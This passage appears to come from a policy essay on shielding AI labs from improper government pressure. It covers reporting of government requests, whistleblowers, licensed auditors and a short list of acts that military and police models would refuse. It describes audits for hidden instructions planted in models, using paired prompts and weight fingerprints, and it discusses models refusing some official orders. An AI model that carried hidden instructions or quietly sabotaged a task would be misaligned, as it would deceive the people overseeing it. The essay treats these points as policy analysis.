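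Publishing only the number of government requests about model releases would not be enough. American law lets companies report some national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499. A lab might get three requests a year to postpone a model, so a range like that would not show whether it had received any. Publishing a short description of each request after a delay would be more useful. The first lab to do this might annoy officials it depends on, which is a reason for all the labs to start together or for Congress to require it.

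**Whistleblowers.** An employee may be the only person willing to reveal an unrecorded government request. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey et al., 2026) reports that the draft bill preceding the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (Americans for Responsible Innovation) criticises the later bill for giving them no way to report violations. Protection should also cover reports of hidden government requests, even when nobody has broken a safety rule. Employees would need to be able to report to Congress, because the Commerce Department may have made the request. Those with classified information could speak only to congressional staff with clearance.

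**Outside audits.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the new Under Secretary would license the organisations that audit the largest labs. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these auditors remained independent of the industry. They also need to be independent of the government, because an auditor that found officials had pressed a lab to weaken a safeguard would depend on the same department for its licence. Congress could let auditors appeal to a court before losing a licence. It could also ask them to compare each lab's record of government requests with changes to its models.

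### What models should refuse

Tom Davidson and his co-authors, who warn that AI could make coups easier, propose that labs bar their models from helping anyone seize power unlawfully. Labs would publish the rule, train models to follow it and write it into government contracts. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already forbids Claude from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company acknowledged that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The rule matters most for the versions that soldiers and police use, so exempting those versions would remove much of its value.

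Auditors would also have to look for hidden instructions. They could adapt the paired tests for political slant by giving the model two tasks that differ only in who benefits. For example, they might ask it to summarise evidence of corruption against the President and then the same evidence against an opponent. Auditors would need the weights and training data too. They should then calculate a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to check that the government is running the model they tested. For classified systems, auditors with clearance could report to Congress.

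The most serious objection is that a company's engineers would decide in advance which presidential orders were lawful, and the model might apply that decision wrongly during a crisis. An enemy could also trick the model into treating a genuine order as part of a coup. A disputed election would be worse, because both sides would claim to be the lawful government.

A short list of prohibited acts would reduce the problem. For example, a model could refuse to plan the arrest of legislators for how they vote, or to help officials ignore a final court ruling, and leave decisions about doubtful orders to people. It should refuse openly and never sabotage the task, so that a commander knows at once to use another system. In a disputed election, it should follow the courts and the official certification rather than the lab's opinion.

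If a lab adopted such a list on its own, the Pentagon might be able to exclude it for doing so under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the supply-chain law. Congress could remove that risk by writing the list into law and applying it to every supplier. Legislators, rather than the company, would then decide what military AI may not do, and officers could train with the rules before they needed them.
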